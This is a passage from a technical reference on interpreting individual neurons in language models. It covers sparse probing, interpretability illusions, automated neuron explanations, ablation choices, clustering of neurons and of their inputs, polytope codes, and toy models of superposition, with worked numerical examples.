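An attention weight is a token's own term divided by the sum of the terms for all the tokens so far. If a head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens, the sum behaves like an average and changes little from one text to another. Gibson measured these sums on a single "calibration text" and then treated them as constants. The combined push of six heads on a neuron becomes

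p₁c(x₁) + p₂c(x₂) + … + pₙc(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, pᵢ depends only on the position, and c is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by c shows which words push the neuron up or down when they appear in the preceding text.

The top words for neuron 704 include "favour", "colour", "whilst", "London" and "NHS", and the bottom words are "favor", "color", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes the neuron as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. The neuron did not activate on the calibration text, so examples from that text could not have suggested this description. However, the lists mix spelling with subject matter, and an article about London in American spelling might also activate the neuron.

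On 1,000 web texts, the estimated push of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true push. The estimates are worse for texts with an unusual share of very common words, such as the Bible, for which they are systematically too low. The test fixes the current token as "the", leaves out the neuron's other inputs, and does not cover what the neuron writes. Even so, it supports the main claim that these neurons respond to something like a running tally of words.

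### Searching for a chosen property

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues picked properties and looked for neurons that detect them, rather than picking a neuron and looking for a pattern. They tested more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" uses sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect a property of a token from at most k neurons. The paper first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the property and tokens without it. It then repeatedly fitted a classifier and dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients, going from 256 neurons down to one. If the classifier still works when k = 1, a single neuron is nearly enough to detect the property.

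They scored each classifier on new text using F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tokens it picks out that really have the property, and recall is the share of the tokens with the property that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 French tokens, and a classifier picks out all of them along with 100 English ones. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.67. High recall with low precision suggests the neuron responds to something broader than French, or to several things. High precision with low recall suggests it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

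The results differed between early and middle layers. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security", using word pairs that share only one word with the term as a comparison. They found many single neurons that distinguished these terms from the comparison pairs almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer respond to "social security" but otherwise respond to different things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

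Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a particular context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the Go programming language. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go code.

To test these neurons, the researchers set them to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a single French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8 per cent. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, it raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. Other contexts were nearly unaffected. The context neurons therefore influence the output, but in a large model a neuron can match a property well and still contribute little to predictions.

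Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved any neuron monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire in comments. A high F1 can also be misleading. One neuron scored above 0.95 for detecting scientific paper titles, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the other tokens to affect the score much.

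### A different pattern in every dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown how easily top examples can mislead. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of these numbers as a neuron. (They are coordinates of the model's output, not neurons in an MLP layer.)

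Among Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped looking.

They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. As a further comparison, some of the top examples came from random directions in the 768-dimensional space.

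| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top examples are real, but they come from how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

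Some patterns carried over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs. About 6 per cent of pairs moved in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice the share expected if the trends in the two datasets were unrelated.

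The result for random directions may not carry over to MLP neurons. An MLP layer has a privileged basis but BERT's output vector does not, so there was little reason for BERT's coordinates to do better than random directions. The dependence on the dataset certainly does carry over. Gurnee and colleagues describe an MLP neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fired on many unrelated phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words that start with "Schönhe".

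Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets. Looking at weaker activations also helps, and OpenAI's Transformer Debugger supports this by showing examples from several parts of a neuron's activation range.

### Scoring a description by prediction

Vague descriptions of a neuron are easy to agree with, so descriptions need to be tested. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions. GPT-4 was first given passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations using only the description and the text. The closer the predictions were to the real values, the higher the description scored.

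Suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 8, and the description covers only the first of the two active tokens. The predictions might be 0, 0, 10 and 0, which would have a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations, where 1 is perfect. A description that covered both active tokens and led to predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 would score 1, even though the last two predictions are too high.

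OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but many neurons may have no short description. OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

A high score shows only that the description predicts the neuron's activations on the test passages, and OpenAI warned that the description might fail on other kinds of text. The description also covers only what activates the neuron, not how the model uses it. The model could use a neuron that fires on full stops to predict a capital letter or to count sentences, and the description would get the same score in either case.

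Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested these descriptions more strictly. They took each one to mean that the neuron fires on all text about a concept and on no other text, and counted any exception as an error. They also intervened on the neuron to test whether it affects how the model uses the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

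Descriptions have since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that using Llama 3.1 to describe 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The lower price makes it practical to describe every unit in a model, but it doesn't resolve the objections from Huang and colleagues.

### Twenty-seven named neurons in one layer

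In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to describe a whole layer, the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, rather than one neuron at a time. Using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, he gave names and roles to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. The other 3,040 or so remain entangled, and he could not read a role from any one of them.

The account centres on neuron 2123, which is strongly active on 11.3 per cent of tokens, often fragments of words. Balogh sorted 20 neurons, including this one, into three groups by how often they fire on those tokens. He then set each group to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

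| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Share of output size | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push toward common words such as "the" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

The size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is a poor measure of its importance. The Core neurons contribute the most but matter much less than the Differentiators. Removing the Specialists slightly improves the model.

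The remaining seven, the "consensus" neurons, fire on most ordinary text. The layer raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187 when none of them fires, and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven do. Balogh concludes that the layer does harm when all seven fire, but this depends on the measure. In those cases, the layer moved 7,674 tokens into first place among the predictions and only 3,530 out of it.

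Balogh summarizes the 27 neurons as a short program in which neuron 2123 determines whether the exception groups run. The program describes which neurons tend to be active together, and the model doesn't execute it step by step. Balogh calls it "diagnostic, not causal", and setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent.

The evidence for the Core as a group is mixed. For each pair of neurons, Balogh divided the number of tokens where both fire by the number where at least one fires. Pairs in the Core score between 0.91 and 0.998. As he points out, two unrelated neurons that each fire 95 per cent of the time would score about 0.90, so only the higher values are impressive. The highest score in an untrained GPT-2 was 0.53.

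Balogh also claims that no other layer has such a structure, but this claim seems even weaker. An automatic search of every layer found no pair above 0.384, but it also found nothing above 0.123 in the last layer, where he already knew the Core existed. Since the search missed the Core there, it could have missed similar groups elsewhere.

The names of the consensus neurons need some caution too. Balogh links neuron 2 to the continuation of clauses, but it fires on 88 per cent of all tokens, so its name can't distinguish most of the text where it is active. The rarer cases where it doesn't fire may be more informative. He studied one small model on one kind of text, and conversations or code might give different results.

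### How much damage depends on the replacement

Gurnee and colleagues set neurons to zero, as does Balogh. This works better for a French neuron, which is nearly inactive on English text, than for Balogh's neuron 2928, which fires on 91 per cent of tokens and has an average activation of 0.79. Zeroing neuron 2928 also removes that steady contribution.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* contains a direct comparison of replacement values in several models. The table below shows how often each model's top prediction was right after half of its attention neurons, chosen at random, received a replacement value:

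| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Value on random tokens | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% |

Every replacement removes the information the neurons carried. The proposed explanation for the rest of the damage is that the replacement also pushes the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches. Values from random tokens do this most, and Mistral loses roughly three times as much accuracy with them as with zeros or means.

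No replacement value is best in every case. Setting 90 per cent of RoBERTa's attention neurons to zero left it with 11.2 per cent accuracy, while setting them to their most common values left it with only 6.4 per cent. Resample ablation usually takes values from a similar input, so the results for random tokens probably overstate the damage it does in a typical experiment.

These are attention neurons, which have no activation function, and most have values spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero. In GPT-2's MLP layers, GELU never goes below about −0.17 but has no upper limit, so a neuron that fires often can have a mean well above zero. The choice between setting neurons to zero and setting them to their mean may matter more there. It would be useful to repeat Balogh's experiments with means to see how much of each group's effect comes from removing the neurons' average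 values.

### What a sample of text can settle

No sample can prove that a neuron responds only to French, because something rare might also activate it, though one clear counterexample would refute the claim. If a rare trigger occurs once in every 100 million tokens on average, a sample of 20 million, like the one Gerstner and Schütze used, has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Finding nothing unexpected in 20 million tokens rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only triggers more common than about one in 7 million. These figures assume that triggers occur independently, but real ones cluster in certain documents, which makes them easier to miss.

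More text also doesn't help much when two properties nearly always occur together, as British spelling and British subjects do. A researcher can instead write texts that separate them, such as a report on a Texas baseball game that uses "colour" and "favourite", and check whether neuron 704 activates. This shows more about what activates the neuron than another thousand typical web pages would. To find out whether the neuron affects the model's predictions, the researcher still has to change its activation.

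Researchers also can't determine from text alone how many properties a description should have. If a neuron's examples include athletes' names and the rules of their sport, "sport" covers both, as Gurnee and colleagues found for several neurons. If they include "prime factors" and fragments of German words, a single label is unlikely to help, and it may be better to split the examples into groups and describe each group.

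## Grouping neurons and grouping the inputs of one neuron

Researchers use the word "clustering" for two operations. One sorts neurons into groups. Goldstein grouped the neurons that push part of a row toward 0 or 1, and neurons in modular addition can be grouped by the frequency they share. The other operation sorts the inputs that activate a single neuron, so that each group of inputs can have its own description.

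Grouping neurons usually takes five steps:

1. Record each neuron's responses to a set of inputs, or take its weights.
2. Choose a measure of how similar two neurons are.
3. Choose a rule that turns the similarities into groups.
4. Look for what the members of a group have in common, and name the group after it.
5. Ablate the group and check whether the model loses the ability that the name predicts.

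### Four neurons and a cutoff

Imagine a model with ten possible inputs and four neurons. Neuron A fires on inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B fires on 2, 3, 4 and 5. C fires on 8 and 9, and D fires on 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. Jaccard similarity, which Balogh used for his Core neurons, is the number of inputs that activate both neurons divided by the number that activate at least one:

| Pair | Activate both | Activate at least one | Jaccard similarity |
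|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B and D | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| C and D | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| A and C, B and C | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the rule links any two neurons with a similarity of at least 0.5, and a group is all the neurons connected by a chain of links. Then A, B and D form a group, and C is alone. Someone naming the group would look at the inputs its members share, which are 2, 3 and 4. The description would leave out D's response to inputs 8 and 9, even though D is one of only two neurons that fire on them.

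The groups depend on both the cutoff and the rule for joining a group. At a cutoff of 0.65, only A and D stay together. At 0.3, all four neurons form one group, including A and C, which have no inputs in common. B's average similarity to A and D is 0.51, so a rule that requires the average to reach a cutoff of 0.55 keeps B out. The chain rule lets B in at the same cutoff because of its link to A.

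A different similarity measure can also change which neurons seem closest. If we divide the number of shared inputs by the size of the smaller response region, C and D score 1, and so do A and D. D then belongs with both A and C, but in a partition each neuron can be in only one group. To keep both of D's roles, we have to let the groups overlap or split D's inputs before grouping the neurons.

Some overlap is also due to chance. Two unrelated neurons that each fire on four of ten inputs share at least three of them about 12 per cent of the time, so a similarity of 0.6 is weak evidence of a connection. If each fired on four of 1,000 inputs, that much overlap would happen by chance in about one in ten million pairs.

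### Activations, weights or shared tokens

Grouping neurons by their weights doesn't require any inputs. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph, where the strength of the link between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them. They looked for 12 groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. To score a grouping, they calculated the share of each group's total link strength that leads outside the group, then added up the shares. This sum, called the n-cut, is 0 for 12 completely separate groups, and about 11 if the groups are equal in size and link strength is unrelated to group membership.

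Any uneven set of weights will produce some grouping, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured each shuffled network. Their small image classifiers nearly always had lower n-cuts after training than before, but fewer had lower n-cuts than their own shuffles. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, made fully connected networks more likely to have lower n-cuts than their shuffles. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reliably had lower n-cuts than 99 out of 100 shuffles. Looking for 4, 7 or 10 groups gave similar results to looking for 12, but looking for 2 did not.

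A low n-cut doesn't guarantee a useful grouping. Some networks had an n-cut close to zero, apparently because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. They found better evidence in a task where each input was two images side by side. The networks' n-cuts differed more from those of their shuffled versions when the answer depended on adding the classes of two different images than when both images belonged to the same class. This would be expected if separate groups of neurons process the two halves.

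This method must be adapted for a transformer, where MLP layers are connected through the residual stream. A researcher would have to calculate the link between two neurons in different layers as the dot product of one's output weights with the other's input weights, which leaves out anything that passes through attention. A one-layer model has no such links, so the researcher would have to compare the neurons' input or output weights instead.

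An informal 2022 project traced which neurons were important for which tokens, linked neurons that shared tokens, and used the Louvain algorithm to find densely connected groups within a layer. If d neurons are important for a token, that token adds 1/(d − 1) to the link between each pair of them, so tokens shared by many neurons count for less. If we treat the ten inputs above as tokens, C and D get a link of 2 and A and B get 1.5, which reverses their order under Jaccard similarity. The tokens also suggest a name for each group, but they leave out the context that may have activated the neurons.

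### Comparing groups with random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the neurons of image classifiers by their weights and, separately, by how closely their pre-activations were correlated. They then removed each group and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

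The two ways of grouping gave similar results, which surprised the researchers because the weights don't record how the network behaves on data. Unusually many groups were more important than nearly all of their random counterparts, but the average group was often no more important than a random one. For a network trained on small photographs and grouped by weights, the average score was 0.68, where 1 means as important as a random group. The average can be low even when a few groups matter a great deal, if most groups matter very little.

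The groups also didn't specialize in particular classes of image. If anything, removing a group affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. But a single artificial image could usually excite a whole group more strongly than it could excite random neurons, so the members seem to detect related visual features. Hod and colleagues recommend clustering as a way to find groups worth studying, but note that it doesn't reveal what a group does. Both of their similarity measures ignore signs, so two neurons that always respond in opposite ways count as alike.

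Neurons can be active together without jointly doing anything useful. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) gives the example of a group of attention heads that all add a similar signal, which the rest of the network then cancels. Removing such a group might even improve the model. A similarity score can't distinguish it from a group that does essential work, so the paper compares the damage from removing each group with that from random controls. It found groups of heads that passed this test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, two models with about a billion parameters each.

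Two tasks may also use the same neurons only because their prompts are similar. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the neurons used in 46 tasks and finds that the tasks cluster into four cognitive domains. To test whether prompt similarity explains this result, it repeats the clustering with prompt similarity instead of neuron overlap, and concludes that it doesn't. Without such a check, a group of "legal" neurons may show only that legal prompts share a lot of words.

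### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The most thorough test of neuron groups so far used a large model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the model on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they estimated every MLP neuron's influence on the top prediction by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how quickly the prediction's log probability changes with that activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together.

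Neurons that are influential on many prompts will often coincide by chance, so each pair's count of shared prompts was compared with the count expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. For example, if two unrelated neurons each appear on 1 per cent of ten million prompts, they will coincide on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. Two neurons were linked only if their count exceeded the expected count by at least eight standard deviations, which in this example means about 1,250 prompts. The Leiden algorithm then searched for groups at six settings, from coarse to fine, because no single setting suited every behaviour.

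One of the resulting groups helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". (The GPT-2 neuron described earlier predicts "an" itself.) The researchers studied six of its neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's output probabilities don't change:

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
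|---|---|
| Set the six neurons to zero | 4.99 |
| Set all MLP neurons to zero except four that rank among the most influential on more than 20 per cent of all prompts | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Setting six random neurons to zero usually had almost no effect, but setting the group's six to zero changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing only the group's six did more damage than removing nearly every MLP neuron in their layers. A possible reason is that many of the other neurons favour words that fit the sentence but not the article, and the six normally outweigh them.

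Removing any one of the six neurons does almost nothing, so someone who ablated them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. This is a good argument for studying groups, and it shows that a neuron can have a role even if ablating it alone has little effect.

The method finds thousands of groups, including one group of nine neurons that determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there". Of the new prompts, 10.3 per cent had a group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, and 3.3 per cent had a group that did so for at least twelve layers. The 10.3 per cent figure is generous because a group could pass using any subset of its layers, and the total combines groups from all six settings. The other 90 per cent or so of prompts may depend on many neurons at once, or on groups that the method missed.

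### Sorting one neuron's examples

Similar groups wouldn't help with a neuron like D, because the inputs that need separating all activate the same neuron. Its activation is a single number, which can be the same for two inputs that activate it for different reasons. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) proposed multiplying the input weights and the residual vector entry by entry, as in a dot product, but keeping the list of products instead of adding them up. Foote calls this list a neuron embedding.

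Take the example neuron from the beginning of this reference, with input weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5. These three residual vectors all give it an activation of 2.5:

| Residual vector | Neuron embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, −1) | 3 |
| (3, 3) | (6, −3) | 3 |
| (0.5, −2) | (1, 2) | 3 |

Foote measures the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The first two embeddings are 0.02 apart, while the first and third are 0.78 apart. The method starts with every example in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest two are more than 0.5 apart. It would put the first two embeddings together and leave the third by itself.

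Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 examples from 10,000 web texts, using only those that activated the neuron to at least 75 per cent of its known maximum. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups of examples, two of them about numbers of events. Another neuron had two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other. A list of 20 examples would probably have missed the rarer one.

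For comparison, Foote also grouped the examples by their residual vectors without multiplying by the neuron's weights. Neuron embeddings gave tighter groups, with a median distance within a group of 0.21 instead of 0.31. The groups were also further apart, with a median distance between groups of 0.73 instead of 0.63. However, the method merges any groups with an average distance below 0.5, so the cutoff alone forces the groups to be fairly far apart. Tighter groups also don't prove that the examples within them share a meaning. A useful baseline would be to multiply the same residual vectors by another neuron's weights. If those groups were just as tight and far apart, the distances would be little evidence about this neuron in particular.

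The method's groups can also depend on the choice of basis, which is arbitrary because the residual stream has no privileged one. Rotating the residual stream by 45 degrees, along with the neuron's weights, changes no activation but reduces the distance between the first and third embeddings in the table from 0.78 to 0.45. This is below the cutoff, so on their own the two examples would now merge. This weakens Foote's argument that, because the method uses numbers the model itself computes, it is unlikely to add structure from outside the model. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment after a few random rotations would show how many of its groups depend on the basis.

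### Counting a neuron's meanings

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, group descriptions of a neuron instead of its activations. Their system works like this:

1. GPT-4o looks at text that strongly activates the neuron and writes several broad descriptions.
2. It splits them into short statements, each with a single condition.
3. A separate model turns each statement into a vector, and a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups similar statements.
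4. GPT-4o rewrites one statement from each group up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations on new text.

The number of groups is the system's estimate of how many concepts activate the neuron. It averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 in the four layers studied in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. This is evidence that rewriting helps, but not that the groups are right, because the main comparison used the same groups without rewriting.

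The counts also depend on how GPT-4o words the descriptions. For one Llama neuron, the three final descriptions are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. The third covers the other two, so the meanings are related. An older method had given the neuron one description, the names of certain US cities, often near a mention of a university, which seems at least as informative. Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may respond to more things than typical neurons do.

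The number of meanings also depends on how far down the activation range we look. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily a neuron's activating examples could be told apart from other text. Neurons scored well on examples from their highest activations and noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. Foote's cutoff of 75 per cent of the maximum would leave out many weaker activations, so Foote's method probably undercounts meanings.

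Even when the groups are right, neuron D can't pass the distinction on. Its output weights are fixed, so it adds a multiple of the same vector whether the input is 2 or 8. If the rest of the model treats those inputs differently, it has to use information from elsewhere, such as neurons A and C.

### Regions where the same neurons fire

This suggests looking at the whole layer at once. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe each input by a code with one digit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. For the neurons A, B, C and D, in that order, the codes are:

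| Inputs | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1101 |
| 5 | 0100 |
| 8, 9 | 0011 |
| 6, 7, 10 | 0000 |

D's digit is the same for 2 and 8, but the full codes differ in three places. The codes for 1 and 2 differ in only one. If we group codes that differ in at most one place, D's inputs separate into 1 to 4 and 8 to 9, as we wanted. (Input 5 joins 6, 7 and 10, whose code differs from its own only in B's digit.)

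Each ReLU neuron has a flat boundary, so the inputs that share a code fill a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Within it, the layer acts as a single linear map plus a constant, because the active neurons pass on their pre-activations and the inactive ones output zero. Crossing one boundary turns a single neuron on or off, which usually changes the map only slightly. Black and colleagues therefore expected a group of neighbouring regions to have one meaning, even when a neuron active in several such groups has many meanings.

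They tested this in GPT-2 Small by running HDBSCAN on the pre-activations for a sample of tokens, and then on the codes alone. They report that most of the activation groups had a single meaning, and that grouping the codes also put similar examples together. Some groups in early layers were as simple as "http" and "https". Groups in later layers included decimal points, spans of time and terms for patients in medical trials. However, people wrote the labels after reading examples, and one label is "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)". In another group, three examples come from the same passage of dialogue.

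Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that the codes work at all, since they discard the size of each activation. But even codes from random neurons would preserve a lot of information about the angles between vectors. If a neuron's boundary passes through the origin in a random direction, the chance that it separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Vectors 18 degrees apart would get different digits from about 307 of 3,072 random neurons, and vectors 90 degrees apart from about 1,536. Grouping these codes would therefore recover much of the grouping already present in the vectors. GPT-2's codes would show that its boundaries separate meanings only if they produced better groups than codes from random neurons.

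Black and colleagues compared a trained image network with an untrained one. They measured the number of boundaries between two images' activations relative to the distance between those activations. In the trained network, this ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The untrained network didn't show this difference.

They also found that regions may not be necessary. When they used a standard method to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2, the directions mostly had single meanings too, although each ran through many regions. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so its neurons don't switch on at a sharp boundary. And a clustering puts each token in only one group, even if the token is part of both a date and a legal citation.

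Black and colleagues also changed activations directly, again in an image network, by lengthening or shortening an activation vector. They recorded when the predicted class changed. If boundaries separate meanings, the class should change where the vector crosses many of them. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero, but the class also changed when they lengthened the vector into areas with few boundaries. They called the prediction only partially supported and were unsure whether regions were worth the extra complexity compared with directions.

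## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things: superposition and other causes

Grouping a neuron's inputs can separate its unrelated triggers, but it doesn't explain why training produces such a neuron. The best-known explanation is superposition, but neurons can also respond to unrelated things even when a network has room for every feature. These cases are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody has a list of the features it represents. Most of the evidence therefore comes from toy models, where the researcher chooses the features.

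### Two features in one dimension

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of features and then restore it. The input x contains one number per feature. Each number is 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and the network tries to rebuild x from h:

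output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which is the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If two directions are not orthogonal, each feature also affects the other's reading. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the results are:

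| Input | h | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The network restores the first three inputs exactly because ReLU removes the false −1, but it fails on the last, where both features are present. No decoder could distinguish that input from one with neither feature, since h is 0 in both cases.

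If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the loss occurs on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of inputs. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always output 0 for the other, which is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs. If features are always 0 or 1, the expected squared error is 0.05 for this dedicated code and 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 for the shared one. Sharing remains better until each feature is active half the time. (If the dedicated network outputs the missing feature's average instead of 0, that point drops to one third.)

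*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the same example to show how much the nonlinearity matters. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the ReLU decoder explains about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains 50 per cent, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore give a poor score to a feature that the network can read well.

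### How sparsity and importance change the solution

Elhage and colleagues next trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last mattered about a thousandth as much as the first. Without the ReLU, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15, however sparse the features were.

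With the ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity. The overlapping features were first arranged in opposite pairs like (1, −1), and other arrangements appeared as the network represented more features.

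Features that are usually active can also share a dimension, but in a different way. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be close to (0.71, 0.71). Each output is then the average of the two features, so (1, 1) is reconstructed correctly but (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5).

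Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue. The decoder restores each colour exactly when it appears alone. Full red and full green together give readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the output has the right colours at half strength. Mixing all three causes worse confusion, since full red with two thirds of green and blue makes salmon but has the same vector as a dark red.

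Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask when the output at least identifies which features are active. A small calculation shows how a negative bias helps. Suppose features are 0 or 1, directions have length 1, and no two directions have a dot product larger than 1/8 in size. With four features active, each active feature has a reading of at least 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and each inactive one has a reading of at most 4/8 = 0.5. A bias of −0.55 pushes every inactive feature's reading below zero while leaving the active ones above it. With five active features, the two ranges overlap, so these bounds no longer guarantee that a bias can separate them.

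For certain very evenly spread directions, some bias provably works for every set of active features up to a size that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. If the active features are random, this size limit grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, because the worst combinations rarely occur.

### Overlapping directions and polysemantic neurons

These results about overlapping directions do not by themselves explain why neurons are polysemantic. The toy model applies no nonlinearity to h, so h has no privileged basis, and its individual components are not neurons like those in an MLP.

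Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can restore each feature to a chosen accuracy. By this definition, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose two features are represented by (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first number in h now rises with one feature and falls with the other, and the second rises with either, so both numbers look polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. When both features are active, h is (0, 1.41), and its dot product with each direction is 1, so each feature is fully recovered without interference from the other.

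A ReLU on the hidden layer changes both examples. In the opposite pair, the second feature is lost because ReLU turns its h = −1 into 0. The rotated features start to interfere because ReLU turns (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), which is no longer perpendicular to (0.71, 0.71).

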